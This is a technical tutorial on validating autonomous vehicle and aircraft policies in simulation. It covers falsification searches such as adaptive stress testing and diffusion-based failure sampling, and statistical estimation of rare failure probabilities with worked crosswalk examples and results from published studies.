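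The guarantee depends most on the real trials being independent random draws from deployment conditions. If the team runs them on a track with no parked trucks, both readings will miss the dummy about 4% of the time there too. The correction will be near zero, and the method will produce an interval around 0.4% that is valid for the track but wrong for the street.

The extra simulations must also come from the same distribution, and the team should not tune the simulator on the pairs it uses for the correction. Badithela and colleagues could match the distribution only approximately. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchenware, and took the extra simulated objects from a separate library that they filtered for similarity.

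The method also estimates an average, so it suits success rates better than rare disasters. Even if 60 pairs all matched, outcomes in the two environments could still differ in up to about 5% of cases.

### Warning signs

The most serious warning sign is a planner and a simulator that share a model. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that was trained by driving among copies of itself, then tested in 1,000 difficult scenarios with different kinds of traffic. It scored 59 out of 100 among its copies, 47 among SMART agents, 45 among IDM agents and 37 in replayed traffic. The replay score is low partly because replayed traffic doesn't react to the planner, but SMART and IDM agents do react, so this doesn't explain the lower scores among them. More training did not solve the problem. After 100 billion steps of experience, the planner almost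 never caused a collision among its copies, but its collision rate in IDM traffic was still about ten times higher.

Several other signs should make a tester trust a simulated result less:

- The team has checked each disturbance on its own but not how often several occur together.
- The simulated drivers always take their most probable action. Hagedorn and colleagues chose this setting to make their runs repeatable, which suits a comparison of planners, but rare behaviour then never occurs.
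- The score rewards staying close to the recorded drive. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that such rules penalise planners that do not imitate people, however well they drive.
- The developers tuned the simulator on earlier versions of the policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that it may then misrank a new policy that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits a flaw in the simulation.
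- The simulated road users get worse as a run goes on. Lu and colleagues found that after eight seconds their agents were off the road up to 1.9 times as often as the recorded ones.
- The report gives a narrow confidence interval but no results for other plausible values of the detection rate or the number of pedestrians.

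## Searching for failures

Once a team has a simulator it can trust, it has to find the runs in which the policy fails. It could draw disturbances at random from the disturbance model, but a good policy may pass hundreds of thousands of such runs in a row. Falsification algorithms use the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. Most of them treat the task as minimising robustness:

find x that minimises ρ(f(x))

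The search succeeds as soon as the robustness ρ is negative.

### Optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning

Black-box optimisation needs the least access to the simulator. It treats the whole sequence of disturbances as one point, runs the simulation from start to finish and gets back a single number, the robustness. Simulated annealing, for example, makes a small random change to the current sequence and runs the simulation again. If the robustness falls, the search keeps the change. If it rises by Δ, the search keeps the change with probability exp(−βΔ), where β controls how much randomness the search allows. With β = 5, a change that raises the margin from 0.4 to 0.6 metres has a 37% chance of being kept. Accepting some safer runs helps the search leave a sequence where every small change raises the robustness even though a failure exists elsewhere.

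Optimisation scales poorly to long runs because it chooses every disturbance at once, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Path planning builds a run piece by piece. The rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), which comes from robot motion planning, repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random target state, such as a position and speed for both the car and the pedestrian.
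2. Find the closest state that the tree has already reached.
3. From there, look for a disturbance that moves the simulation towards the target.
4. Add the resulting state to the tree, and stop if it is a failure.

Many runs share the same opening, which the tree search has to find only once. But the algorithm must be able to read the simulator's state and restore earlier states. It also needs a measure of distance between states, and it is unclear whether a difference of 2 metres should count as larger or smaller than a difference of 2 metres per second. If disturbances can drive the system to only a small part of the state space, most random targets are unreachable and the tree grows slowly.

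Reinforcement learning trains the tester's policy, which maps the current state to the next disturbance. Many of these algorithms only need to reset the simulator and step it forward. They work despite randomness that the tester does not control, and they suit long runs because a policy is more compact than a full list of disturbances. However, according to Corso and colleagues, they require many simulations, and training can be complex and brittle.

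| Approach | Access it needs | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | One safety score per run | Long runs with many disturbances |
| Path planning (RRT) | The state, and a way to return to earlier states | Hidden state, mixed units, uncontrolled randomness, very long runs |
| Reinforcement learning | Reset and step forward, usually the state | Small simulation budgets, poorly chosen training settings |

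### Adaptive stress testing

A search that only minimises robustness can return failures that hardly matter. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve across the road too late for any policy to avoid a crash. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (AST), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) present a method that looks for the most likely failure instead.

The method turns testing into a Markov decision process in which the tester is the decision-maker. At each step the tester chooses a disturbance x, the simulator advances, and the tester receives a reward:

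| Situation | Reward R(s, x) |
|---|---|
| The run has ended in a failure | R_E, a constant of zero or more |
| The run has ended without a failure | −d, where d is how far the run was from failing |
| The run is still going | log p(x \| s) |

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so maximising the sum also maximises the probability of the whole sequence. The tester can use the miss distance d to identify which harmless runs came closest to failing.

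The crude crosswalk policy brakes only after two alarms. With R_E set to zero, a run with a pedestrian, one alarm and one silent reading earns ln 0.1 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.2 = −4.14. A run with a pedestrian and two silent readings earns −5.52, so the tester learns to prefer the more likely failure. An empty crosswalk with two silent readings earns −0.21 before the penalty for ending without a failure. If that penalty were only 2, this harmless run would total −2.21, more than any failure earns. The penalty must exceed 3.93 for the tester to earn more by causing a collision.

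In practice researchers set the penalty far higher. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simulated car at a crosswalk with a penalty of 10,000, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end of the run. The standard reward ignores how severe a failure is, so a light scrape counts as much as a fatal impact. Once the tester can cause a collision, it can increase its reward only by making the collision more likely.

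The system under test can remain a black box, but the simulator around it has to output the probability of each disturbance. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, which tests a commercial flight-planning component that was still in development. The component takes a complete flight plan at once, so it makes no sequence of decisions that a tester could disturb. They treated each waypoint as a step and ran the component only when the plan was complete, which also avoided many computationally demanding runs. The search found more failures, and more likely ones, than random simulation did, and the team aimed to report them to the developers before deployment.

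### A tree search over random seeds

Lee and colleagues received the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they could not see. They therefore let the tester control only the simulator's random numbers, which a computer generates from a seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers. At each step, the tester picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. The list of seeds reproduces a run exactly, so it can be used in place of the hidden state.

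The search works like the planner POMCP, with seeds in place of actions. At each node, it tries a new random seed if the node has fewer than about kN^α seeds after N visits, and otherwise chooses among the existing ones. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the limit is about 25 seeds after 100 visits. Without a limit, the search would try a new seed every time and never identify the ones worth following. The best run often ends with seeds picked at random after the search has left the tree, which the tree does not store. The search therefore saves the whole list of seeds whenever a run earns the highest total reward so far.

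Seeds make the method easy to attach to almost any simulator, but consecutive seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot make a promising disturbance slightly larger or smaller. Koren and colleagues compared the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes the relative positions and speeds as input and sets the disturbances more directly. With two pedestrians, the network's best failure had a total reward of −52, against −161 for the tree search. Removing the sensor noise from the tree search's run would have improved its total to −104, because small, useless errors had accumulated at every step. The tree search also used one seed to move both pedestrians, so it could not adjust them separately.

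The network needed 1 million simulator steps for this scenario. Koren and colleagues give 1.6 billion for the tree search, but that total covers 100 searches, so one search took about 16 million. In an easier scenario, where the pedestrian only had to keep walking, one tree search took about 18,500 steps and the network took 800,000. The network is the better choice for hard problems, but its advantage is smaller than it appears from the published totals.

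### Finding what an update made worse

A team that replaces one version of a policy with another often wants to know where the new version fails and the old one does not. It could search for failures of the new version and replay each on the old, but many of them would turn out to affect both. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators side by side with the same seeds and combines their results in one reward:

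| Term | When it applies |
|---|---|
| + R_E | The new system fails |
| − d_new | The new system ends its run safely |
| − R_E | The old system fails |
| + d_old | The old system ends its run safely |
| + log p_new + log p_old | Every step before both runs end |

Suppose the old car uses the look-twice plan, which drives on only after two silent readings, and the new car brakes only after two alarms. If a pedestrian is present and both readings are silent, both cars hit the pedestrian and the two R_E terms cancel. After one alarm and one silent reading, only the new car hits the pedestrian, so the search returns that case. With the same seed, the two simulators draw the same disturbances as long as the systems behave alike. Once the systems diverge, the disturbances can differ too, because their probabilities depend on the state.

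Lee and colleagues built the method to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, and the tree search needed no changes. The reward is biased because it increases with d_old, so it favours cases where the old system avoids a collision by a wide margin over those where it narrowly avoids one.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Adaptive stress testing aims for a single best answer, so it tends to return the same kind of failure again and again, a problem known as mode collapse. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, set out to sample from the full distribution of failures:

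p(x | failure) ∝ p(x) · I{ρ(f(x)) ≤ r_fail}

where r_fail is the robustness at which a run counts as a failure. Passing runs drop out, and failures keep their relative probabilities. For the crude crosswalk policy, an ideal sampler would return each of the two sequences with one alarm 44% of the time and the double silence 11% of the time.

Their method, DiFS, uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. In training, a program adds noise to known examples in small steps and the network learns to undo each step. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new example. Here the examples are sequences of disturbances, and the network also takes the desired robustness as an input. The algorithm works as follows:

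1. Draw a batch of sequences from the disturbance model, run them and record their robustness.
2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of the batch falls below, for example the lowest 50%, and train the network on the batch.
3. Ask the network for new sequences, with desired robustness values spread evenly between the threshold and r_fail.
4. Run the new sequences and record the robustness they really have, which may differ from what the tester asked for.
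5. Add them to the data, lower the threshold to match the new batch, and retrain on every stored sequence at or below the previous threshold.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the threshold reaches r_fail.

The threshold has to change gradually because the first batch may contain no failures for the network to imitate. The network can still learn what the samples closest to failure have in common and generate samples that are closer still. Giving the network the desired robustness as an input also helps. On a small test problem, the algorithm needed about four rounds with this input and eight without it.

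To find out whether the sampled failures were realistic, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 true failures for each of five problems by random simulation. A simulated lunar lander required 2 billion runs, equal to 520 days on one processor core. They then measured density, which is high when samples fall where true failures are common, and coverage, the share of true failures with a sample nearby. The table compares DiFS with adaptive stress testing and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the runs closest to failure:

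| Problem | Method | Samples that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | none | none |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | DiFS | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |

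On the lander problem, adaptive stress testing produced the most failures but missed nearly all of the variety in possible failures. On the F-16 problem, which has 1,200 disturbance values per run, DiFS took 7.6 hours to train, compared with 12.9 for adaptive stress testing and 0.7 for the cross-entropy method.

### A commercial truck planner

Researchers had mostly tried these methods on simple driving models that fail often. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a commercial truck planner, in collaboration with Torc Robotics. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, while noise shifts the other vehicle's perceived position. In random tests, the Intelligent Driver Model collided in 40.1% of runs and the commercial planner in none.

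Real sensor noise is expensive to measure and differs between hardware versions. Warner and colleagues instead wrote the noise model as the largest error that a safety requirement would allow. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and these standard deviations, where x is the distance ahead and y the distance to the side, in metres:

σ_x = 0.02x + 1

σ_y = 0.00625y + 0.2

For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, the standard deviation is 2 metres lengthwise and 0.225 metres sideways. A sensor that meets the requirement makes errors no larger than these, so Warner and colleagues argue that the truck should be at least as safe with it as in the tests.

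That argument holds for the size of the errors but not for their pattern. The model has no constant bias and draws new noise at each step, whereas a real sensor may be wrong in the same direction for several seconds. At the crosswalk, making both readings fail together raised the collision rate fivefold without changing the miss rate of either. To serve as a true upper bound, a requirement on sensor error would also have to limit bias and persistence.

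After 1,000 training runs for each of the two search methods, the results were:

| Method | Runs | Time | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 26 h 14 min | 0% | no collisions | not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 5 h 32 min | 94.6% | $0.023 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3 h 53 min | 3.1% | $0.52 | −1,491 |

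The costs are for a rented cloud computer at $1.20 an hour and leave out training, which took another 9 hours for adaptive stress testing and 13 for diffusion sampling. Even with training, each search cost about $20 or less, while the random runs cost about $31 and found no failures.

Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions than diffusion sampling, but nearly all of them followed a similar pattern. Diffusion sampling found only nine, which were more varied and much more probable under the noise model. Adaptive stress testing is therefore the better choice for a team that wants a reproducible failure quickly, and diffusion sampling for one that wants to know what is likely to go wrong. The trained stress tester also caused a collision in all 200 runs when the vehicle cut in 5 metres closer or farther away, so the weakness did not depend on one exact layout.

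### A find rate is not a failure probability

The figure of 94.6% describes how good the tester is at causing collisions and says nothing about how often the truck would have one. The clearest demonstration comes from Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, who simulated a car with a noisy sensor at a four-way intersection. A second vehicle arrives from one of four directions. They first ran about 771 million random simulations over three weeks to collect at least 1,000 true failures for each direction, then trained a diffusion sampler for each:

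| Second vehicle comes from | Random runs | True failure rate | Sampler's find rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707 million | 1.45 per million | 21.3% | 0.80 |
| West | 50 million | 21.7 per million | 0.9% | 0.43 |
| East | 11 million | 92.5 per million | 1.6% | 0.78 |
| North | 2.5 million | 757 per million | 0.5% | 0.90 |

Collisions with a vehicle from the north are about 520 times as common as collisions with one from the south, yet the sampler's find rate is lowest for the north and highest for the south. Ranking the four situations by find rate would therefore put the rarest problem first. To estimate a probability from sampled failures, a tester has to correct for how much the sampler favoured each one. The true rates in the table apply only to this simulation, because Wang and colleagues set the noise high enough for failures to occur at a reasonable rate.

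The samplers also miss different failures. For vehicles from the west, coverage was 0.43, so more than half of the known failures had no sampled failure close to them. Measuring this required the reference set of failures from three weeks of random runs. Most teams will not have such a set, and they could not collect one for a policy that fails once in a billion runs.

### What an empty search means

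A search may find nothing because no failure exists or because the search is poor. Lee and colleagues found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the 100 aircraft encounters they searched, and they describe the status of the other 82 as uncertain. At the intersection, the cross-entropy method found no collisions with vehicles from the south, although random simulation had already recorded 1,028 of them.

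A stress tester's settings can determine how often it finds failures. When Warner and colleagues tuned theirs, a learning rate of 0.0003 produced collisions in 96% of runs, while 0.001 and 0.00005 each produced them in 3%. A team that had tried only one of the poor values might have attributed the low collision rate to a good planner rather than a weak test.

As a safeguard, testers can plant a known fault in the policy, such as a braking threshold that is too high, and check that the search finds it. They can also measure how well the tests fill the space of possible disturbances. Corso and colleagues describe a measure called star discrepancy, the largest difference between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space. If a region makes up 10% of the space but has only 2% of the tests, the discrepancy is at least 8 percentage points. Testers can also stop when further tests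 no longer improve coverage. With either coverage check, they can still miss a small pocket of failures between the tests, where rare failures often lie.

### Grouping, judging and fixing failures

Three hundred collisions are too many for engineers to study one by one, and most of them may have the same cause. Lee and colleagues sorted their aircraft cases by hand. Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation among the noise sequences. They then grouped the sequences by these patterns and converted each group back into one typical sequence, called an "eigenfailure".

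This gave three groups for the collisions from adaptive stress testing. The typical sequences caused collisions again in every scenario tested. The patterns also showed which moments mattered most, usually those just before impact, and exposed a fault in the tester. A collision required noise that pushed the perceived vehicle to the left, but the tester had also learned to push it to the right beforehand, for no benefit. An engineer who assumed the rightward push contributed to the collision would look for a cause that does not exist. The patterns are also a rough summary, since the first three explain only 40% of the variation in the lengthwise noise.

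Another option is to describe each group in words or logic. Corso and colleagues mention a method that searches for a short temporal-logic formula where any disturbances that satisfy it cause a failure. In the crosswalk example, the description "a pedestrian is present and at least one reading is silent" covers all three failures of the crude policy.

Next, someone has to judge whether each group is plausible and whether the policy could have done better. In two of the three crosswalk scenarios that Koren and colleagues tested, the pedestrian turned towards the car and was to blame. In the third, the pedestrian walked across, and the car reacted late because it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. Only this case suggests a fix, which is to make the car watch the pavement as well. Koren and colleagues conclude that only collisions for which the car is responsible should count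 as failures, though that requires a formal model of blame.

Warner and colleagues used a physical test instead. They calculated the braking needed to avoid each of the nine collisions that diffusion sampling found and compared it with the truck's maximum of 7 metres per second squared. For example, a truck closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 5 metres ahead needs to brake at 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres per second squared, which is more than it can manage. With a gap of 10 metres, it needs only 5. They classed the four collisions that required more than the maximum as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures. Another ten runs were near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

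A planner that reacted sooner might have avoided some of the four "unavoidable" collisions. On average, the time to collision became dangerously short 2.24 seconds before impact, but the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. Engineers should therefore check when a collision became unavoidable and what the planner did before then.

After a fix, the team has to replay the old failures and search again. Suppose it patches the crude crosswalk policy to brake when an alarm is followed by silence. The replayed failure disappears, but silence followed by an alarm still leads to a collision, and the failure probability falls only from 0.036 to 0.020. Had the team grouped the failures first, it would have changed the braking threshold and removed both failures. A changed policy also behaves differently from the first step onward, so an old sequence of disturbances may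 no longer cause a failure merely because the timing has shifted. A differential search can check whether the fix has created new failures.

In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) used sampled failures to plan the car's path. They cut the intersection samplers from 1,000 denoising steps to one, which reduced the time to draw 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28. At each decision, the new planner samples 200 noise sequences, simulates them, keeps the 40 most dangerous and chooses a path that stays as far as possible from the other vehicle in all of them. In 130,000 random runs each, the old controller had 29 collisions and the new planner had 11. However, both failed to reach their destination in time in more than 85% of runs. The samplers had also learned the old controller's failures, so the new planner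 may have failure modes of its own that 130,000 random runs are too few to reveal. Finding them would require a new search with samplers trained on the new planner.

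## Estimating how often the policy fails

A tester can estimate how often the policy would fail in operation by drawing disturbances from the disturbance model and counting the failures. The tester can also draw disturbances from another distribution and correct for the difference between the two distributions.

### Direct sampling

Direct sampling, also known as Monte Carlo simulation, draws N sequences of disturbances from the disturbance model, runs them and takes the share that fail:

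P̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ I{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ}

This estimate is correct on average for any system, however many disturbances a run contains. If the true probability is P, the relative error (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by P) is

√( (1 − P) / (N P) )

For rare failures, the relative error of the estimated failure rate is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so getting it down to 10% takes about 100 failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² runs. The look-twice plan at the crosswalk, which fails in 0.4% of approaches, needs about 25,000 runs. A policy that fails once in a billion runs needs 100 billion.

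With few failures or none, the upper confidence limit matters more than the estimate. The exact 95% limit is the failure probability at which a result this good would have only a 5% chance. If no run fails, the limit U solves

(1 − U)ᴺ = 0.05, so U ≈ 3/N

Warner and colleagues tested a truck planner in 2,000 random simulated runs, and it never crashed. By the rule of three, if a policy never fails in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. These runs therefore support only a failure rate below about 0.15%, and only for the simulated scenario and noise. A planner that crashes on average once in 1,000 runs would still get through 2,000 without a crash 13.5% of the time.

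One failure raises the limit from 3/N to 4.7/N, and two raise it to 6.3/N. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors does not work with such small counts. For three failures in 2,000 runs, it gives an interval from −0.02% to 0.32%, while the exact two-sided interval runs from 0.03% to 0.44%. These limits assume that the team fixed the number of runs in advance. If the team changes the policy after a failure, it has to restart the count of runs and failures.

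### The road-miles calculation

The same arithmetic explains why developers turned to simulation. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel on the road to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmarks were the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported crashes |
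|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the benchmark, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the benchmark, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to reach the first figure for deaths and about 500 years to reach the last.

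Kalra and Paddock base the 275 million miles on the binomial distribution, and use the normal distribution only where they expect more than 30 failures. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such calculations for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash numbers, but this criticism matters little here.

Another objection is that engineers already know something about a car before it goes on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, argues that they should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. For example, suppose a car causes either 0.1 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles. After 100 million miles without a death, an engineer who was 90% confident in the lower rate should be 98% confident, and one who was 50% confident should be 87% confident. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard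 to prove and that the result depends heavily on the initial confidence. Much of that initial confidence has to come from simulation.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws its runs from a proposal distribution q, under which failures are more common, and gives each run a weight to correct for this:

P̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) I{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ}, with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

If the proposal distribution q makes a failure 1,000 times as likely as it is under the operating distribution p, the estimate counts that failure as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every failure that can occur under p.

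Suppose a system fails when a sensor error exceeds 4, and the error follows a standard normal distribution. The true failure probability is 3.17 in 100,000, so 1,000 direct runs will almost certainly contain no failure. A normal proposal centred at 4 instead produces a failure in about half the runs. The weight is

w(x) = e^(8 − 4x)

An error of 4 has a weight of 0.00034, and an error of 5, which is much less likely in operation, has a weight of 0.000006. Safe runs count as zero. Averaging over 1,000 runs gives an estimate with a relative error of about 7%. Direct sampling would need about 7 million runs to be as accurate.

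Suppose the system also fails when the error is below −4. The true probability doubles to 6.33 in 100,000, but the same proposal will still give an estimate of about 3.17, with a reported error of 7%. The 95% interval of roughly 2.7 to 3.6 excludes the true value. The method is still unbiased in theory because the proposal can produce an error below −4, but it does so only about once in 1.6 quadrillion runs, and that run would have a weight of at least 26 billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

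A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, computed here from the weights of the failing runs:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust the estimate, because it means a few heavily weighted failures dominate the result. An adequate one does not show that the proposal covers every failure region. In the example, it is about 180 out of some 500 failures, and it is just as high when the proposal misses half the failure probability, because it is calculated only from the failures that were sampled. A tester who knows about both regions can draw half the runs from a normal distribution centred at 4 and half from one centred at −4, which brings the relative error back to 7% of the correct total.

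### The cross-entropy method

The best possible proposal is the distribution of failures itself. Every failure would then have a weight of exactly P, and a single run would give the answer, but constructing this proposal requires knowing P already. The cross-entropy method approximates it in rounds, within a simple family such as normal distributions:

1. Draw runs from the current proposal, which at first is close to the disturbance model.
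2. Set a temporary threshold that the most dangerous runs pass, usually the worst 1% to 20%.
3. Fit the proposal to those runs, weighted by p/q.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches true failure, then use the final proposal for importance sampling.

In the one-sided sensor example, with a threshold at the worst 10% and a fixed spread, the centre of the proposal moves from 0 to 1.76, then 3.32, then 4.23. Three rounds are enough to reach an event that would almost never appear in the first round.

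*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a neural-network driving policy on a simulated highway, with other drivers modelled on recorded traffic. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as direct sampling, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer. Its chief weakness is that it samples from a simple family of distributions. A single normal distribution cannot closely fit two separate failure regions, so it either covers only one or spreads so widely that the weights become erratic.

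### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting does not need a family of distributions. It breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events, using a series of falling robustness levels ε₁ > ε₂ > … > ε_K, where the last level is failure:

P(fail) = P(ρ < ε₁) · P(ρ < ε₂ | ρ < ε₁) · … · P(ρ < ε_K | ρ < ε_K₋₁)

The tester simulates a batch of runs with disturbances drawn from the disturbance model, keeps the most dangerous runs (for example, the top tenth), and copies them to refill the batch. The tester then varies each copy by a random walk through nearby disturbance sequences that stay below the current level, so that the copies spread out. The tester uses the new batch to set the next level.

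In the sensor example, keeping a tenth of the runs each time sets the levels at sensor errors of 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. About 31.7% of the runs beyond 3.72 also exceed 4, so the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.317 = 3.17 in 100,000. If the random walks made the copies independent, 1,000 runs at each of the five levels would give a relative error of about 20%, and reducing it to 7% would take about 42,000 runs in total. That is far more than the 1,000 needed with a good proposal, but far fewer than 7 million. In practice the copies resemble one another, so the relative error is larger unless the walks are long, and each step of a walk requires another simulation.

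According to Corso and colleagues, splitting handles many disturbances better than the cross-entropy method does. They cite *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019), which used splitting in the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial driving system, Comma AI's OpenPilot. Industry practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already used splitting in scenario testing, but named scenarios with many dimensions as a key limitation. Splitting can also miss a failure region if the runs that lead there do not look dangerous at the early levels. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with adaptive importance sampling to handle several failure regions.

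### Bayesian safety validation

Cross-entropy and splitting need a score that shows how close a run came to failing, but some systems only pass or fail. Some simulators are also too slow for thousands of runs. For these cases, *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a surrogate, a statistical model of where the system fails that takes little compute to run. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts a failure probability for each test condition and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction.

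Each round adds three tests: one at a likely condition where the surrogate is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and one drawn at random from the predicted failure region. After the last round, the tester evaluates the surrogate on a fine grid and adds up the probability of all conditions where it predicts failure.

The main test system was a neural network that finds the runway in images from a flight simulator. The inputs were the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, and a run counted as a failure if the network didn't detect the runway. After 999 runs, 571 of them failures, the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. Direct sampling would have found about six failures in 999 runs, giving a relative error of about 40%. The true probability is unknown, but on three artificial problems with known answers, the method's relative error after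 999 runs was below 1%. On one of these problems, after only 90 runs, the error was 3.6% using all three kinds of test and 94% using boundary tests alone.

Moss and colleagues demonstrated the method with only one or two inputs. Their grid has 500 points per input, so two inputs need 250,000 evaluations of the surrogate and six would need more than 10¹⁶. Other ways of sampling the surrogate avoid the grid, but fitting the surrogate also takes more runs as inputs are added, and the fitting time grows with the cube of the number of runs. The surrogate may also miss a failure region between the tested points, and further sampling from the surrogate will not find it.

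### State-dependent proposals

A run of 200 steps with six disturbances per step has 1,200 random numbers, too many for a simple proposal over whole sequences. A state-dependent proposal q(x | s) instead chooses each disturbance according to the current state of the simulation. The weight of a run is then a product over its steps:

w = Πₜ p(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

The ideal choice multiplies the ordinary probability of a disturbance by the chance of failure in the state s′ that follows, relative to the chance of failure now:

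q(x | s) = p(x | s) · P_fail(s′) / P_fail(s)

The crude crosswalk policy, which brakes only after two alarms, has a failure probability of 0.036. The ideal proposal always includes a pedestrian and makes the first reading an alarm with probability 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.36 = 0.44. After an alarm, it always makes the second reading silent, since another alarm would stop the car. After a silent first reading, the car will fail whatever comes next, so the proposal keeps the second reading's original probabilities. Every run fails and has a weight of exactly 0.036. A proposal that ignored the state would have to treat the second reading the same way whether the first was an alarm or silent.

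In real problems, P_fail(s) is unknown. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a neural network to output the mean and spread of the next disturbance for each state. Their algorithm, SPAIS, keeps a set of runs. In each round, it replaces some of them with new runs that better represent likely failures, then trains the network on the updated set.

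They compared it with direct sampling, the cross-entropy method and an earlier proposal trained by reinforcement learning. The test systems were a pendulum that a controller must keep upright, a car at a crosswalk, an aircraft collision avoidance system and an F-16 ground collision avoidance system. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial, and the table gives the average relative error over ten trials, ignoring its sign:

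| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Direct | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Crosswalk | 5.90 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoidance | 2.23 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 | 6.59 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy proposal sampled falls to only one side. Its estimates were on average 54% too low but varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials, so repeating the trial would have made the wrong answer look more certain. The reference values come from 10 million direct runs, which included only about 196 pendulum failures, so the pendulum's reference value has a relative error of about 7%. This comparison therefore cannot measure an error smaller than the 6% for SPAIS.

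### A whole driving system in 2026

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete recent application to driving, and builds on studies that Feng, Liu and colleagues published in 2021 and 2023. Liu, Wang and colleagues first simulate ordinary traffic. Models trained on recorded traffic may not crash at realistic rates, so the researchers add human error by making a simulated driver sometimes overlook a neighbouring vehicle. They adjust how often this happens until the mix of crash types matches real statistics.

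The proposal then changes one vehicle at a time. For each vehicle near the tested car, the simulator multiplies the probability of each possible manoeuvre by the chance that it would cause a crash if a typical human were driving the tested car, and adds up the results. It makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the vehicle with the highest total, while all the others drive normally.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on a simulated urban test track. With human drivers only, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. About 3,500 laps with Autoware gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

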